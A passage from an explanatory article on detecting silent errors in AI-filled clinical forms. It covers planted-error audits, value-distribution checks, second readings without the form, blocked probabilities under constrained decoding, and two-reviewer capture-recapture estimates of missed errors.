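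*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI system that assesses teaching videos, then asked experts to verify it. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They did better when the system had reported something that wasn't there (51%) than when it had missed something (40%), which is another reason to begin an audit with the source.

The catch rate can be used to estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. If they catch 44% of planted errors and find 22 real ones in the same batch, there were probably about 50 real errors:

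$$\frac{22}{0.44} = 50$$

This assumes planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. They may well be easier to spot, because people can plant only the kinds of errors they have thought of. Even the Leapfrog cases come from incidents that somebody had already discovered.

### Too many answers in one place

A program can also look for silent errors without checking any single answer. It counts how often each value appears in a field and compares this with what the clinic would expect, perhaps from last year's audit. Suppose the form for allergy risk includes "unknown", and "low" is the first option:

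| Value (invented) | Correct answers in the audit | All forms this month | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 20% | 34% | +14 |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| High | 10% | 11% | +1 |
| Unknown | 20% | 5% | −15 |

If this month's patients are like last year's, at least 15% of the forms must be wrong, because the extra "low" and "high" answers should have been other options. In general, to find the minimum share of wrong answers, take the absolute difference between each option's share this month and last year, add these differences, and halve the total. The most likely explanation here is that the model picks the first option when it can't determine the answer.

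A sudden change in the pattern is especially useful for finding silent errors. Patient Safety Solutions has seen cases where a doctor was used to picking the first drug in a category, and then a software update put another drug at the top. If orders for that drug jump on the day of the update, a change in patients' needs is unlikely to be the reason.

For lists, the warning sign is that many have exactly the minimum length. The developer can check whether the minimum is responsible by changing it and running the same documents again. Barali and Paudel did this with documents that held at most two true items. Raising the minimum shown in the schema from 3 to 5 lengthened the lists by 0.61 entries on average, and by 1.20 for Qwen3.5-27B.

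Distribution checks take little enough computation to run on every output, but they don't show which forms are wrong. They also miss errors that cancel out. If ten forms have "low" where they should have "high", and ten others have the reverse, the totals don't change. A model that spreads its guesses evenly, as GPT-5.6 did when it was given legal exam options without the questions, would be hard to catch this way. On the other hand, a default may be common because it is usually right. Nearly all amoxicillin orders at an ordinary clinic should be marked "oral".

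### A second reading without the form

Running the same form twice often repeats the same error, because the model is under the same pressure to fill each field both times. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) instead had GPT-4o read business invoices in two ways. In one call, the model had to supply a value for each field. In the other, it scanned the whole document and listed the values it found. A value that appears only in the first reading is suspicious, because the model may have produced it just to fill the field.

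Kumar measured how well different signals separated right values from wrong ones. Each signal's score is the chance that a randomly chosen right value gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Score |
|---|---:|
| Model's average token probability | 0.705 |
| Agreement among five runs of the form | 0.744 |
| Agreement between the two kinds of reading | 0.828 |
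| How clearly software could read the scanned text | 0.896 |
| All signals except those from the second reading | 0.911 |
| All signals | 0.928 |

The second reading did better than five runs of the form, though part of its advantage may come from a classifier that Kumar trained for this purpose. The second reading added little once the other signals were available. It might matter more for a clean transcript, because many of the errors here came from text that was hard to read.

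The test set had only 267 values, and Kumar works for a company that processes documents. One of the main results also can't be right. Kumar reports that after the system set aside the least certain 20% of values, 99.1% of the rest were correct. But about 26.6% of all values were wrong, so even if every value set aside had been wrong, only about 92% of the rest would have been correct.

To apply this idea, the clinic could ask the model for an ordinary summary of each consultation, without mentioning the form, and compare it with the completed form. It should check any field that the summary contradicts or omits. Some of these will be false alarms, because a summary leaves out minor details. The comparison will also miss errors if the model misunderstands the doctor in the same way both times. Using a different model for the summary might help, although models can share misunderstandings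 too.

The comparison is more useful if it shows which field may be wrong. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) presents a tool that scores the trustworthiness of each field, so a reviewer with little time can start with the lowest-scoring ones. It works with closed models that don't reveal their token probabilities. Goh and Mueller, who work for the company behind the tool, report that it detects errors better than existing methods.

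### The probability that the format blocked

In the earlier allergy example, the model gave "unknown" a probability of 0.70, but the software blocked it. A developer could record this blocked probability for every field and send forms with high values to a person for review. Recording it takes almost no extra work if the developer runs the model, but many commercial services don't provide the necessary probabilities.

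There seems to be no published test of this exact signal. Dmitriev and Liba (2026) came closest in *Native Association*. They trained a small model to fill in a structured record of the players in a sports photograph. After the model produced an answer under constrained decoding, they ran it over the same answer without the blocking and recorded the original probability of each value. These probabilities separated right shirt numbers from wrong ones with a score of 0.879, on the same scale as Kumar's scores. Keeping only the half of the numbers with the highest probabilities raised the share that was right from 71% to 96%.

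The original probability, $p$, combines two kinds of uncertainty. For a one-token value, it equals the probability after blocking, $q$, times the total probability of all permitted values, $Z$. A low $p$ can mean that the model put most of its probability on answers the format didn't allow (low $Z$), or that it spread its probability across several permitted answers (low $q$). Dmitriev and Liba's result doesn't show how much each contributed. But $q$ can be informative by itself. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) found that probabilities from a constrained JSON format with single-letter answers were good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

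Blocked probability could also cause many false alarms. If a model puts most of its probability on "five hundred" when the format requires 500, the software blocks that probability even though the model is not uncertain about the dose. A developer could reduce this problem by counting only blocked tokens that begin phrases such as "unknown" or "not stated". If the model is confidently wrong, there may be no blocked probability to record. In Dmitriev and Liba's test, the same kind of score was almost useless for judging whether the model had located a player correctly (0.507).

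### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Suppose two reviewers independently audit the same 1,000 orders. One finds 40 errors and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. Together they have found 50 different errors, but some probably remain. The overlap gives an estimate of how many:

| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it |
|---|---:|---:|
| First reviewer found it | 20 | 20 |
| First reviewer missed it | 10 | about 10 |

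The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 40 errors, or half. If the second reviewer also finds half of all errors, then the 30 they found are half of a total of 60. As a formula, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ errors found by each reviewer and $m$ found by both:

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

So about 10 errors were missed by both reviewers. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, then count how many of them turn up in a second catch. The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. If the reviewers had found only 15 of the same errors, it would be 80.

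The calculation assumes that an error one reviewer has found is no easier for the other to find than any other error. This is rarely true, because some errors are obvious and others are hard for everybody. Suppose there are really 100 errors. Each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each of the 50 easy ones, but only a 10% chance of finding each of the 50 hard ones:

| Expected number | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total |
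|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Actual errors | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by each reviewer | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Found by both | 32 | 0.5 | 32.5 |

The formula gives a total of 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62 errors. The two reviewers have found 57 or 58 between them, so the clinic would conclude that only about 5 remain, when more than 40 do. The reviewers agree so often because they are mostly finding the same easy errors, which makes both look more thorough than they are.

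The estimate will also be too low if the reviewers discuss their cases or both see the model's answer first, since they are then likely to miss the same errors. It can be too high if they look for different errors. If one checked mostly doses and the other mostly routes, they would find few of the same errors even if they had missed almost nothing between them. With silent errors, the estimate is more likely to be too low, because both reviewers tend to miss plausible wrong answers, so the clinic should treat 60 as closer to a minimum than a best guess.
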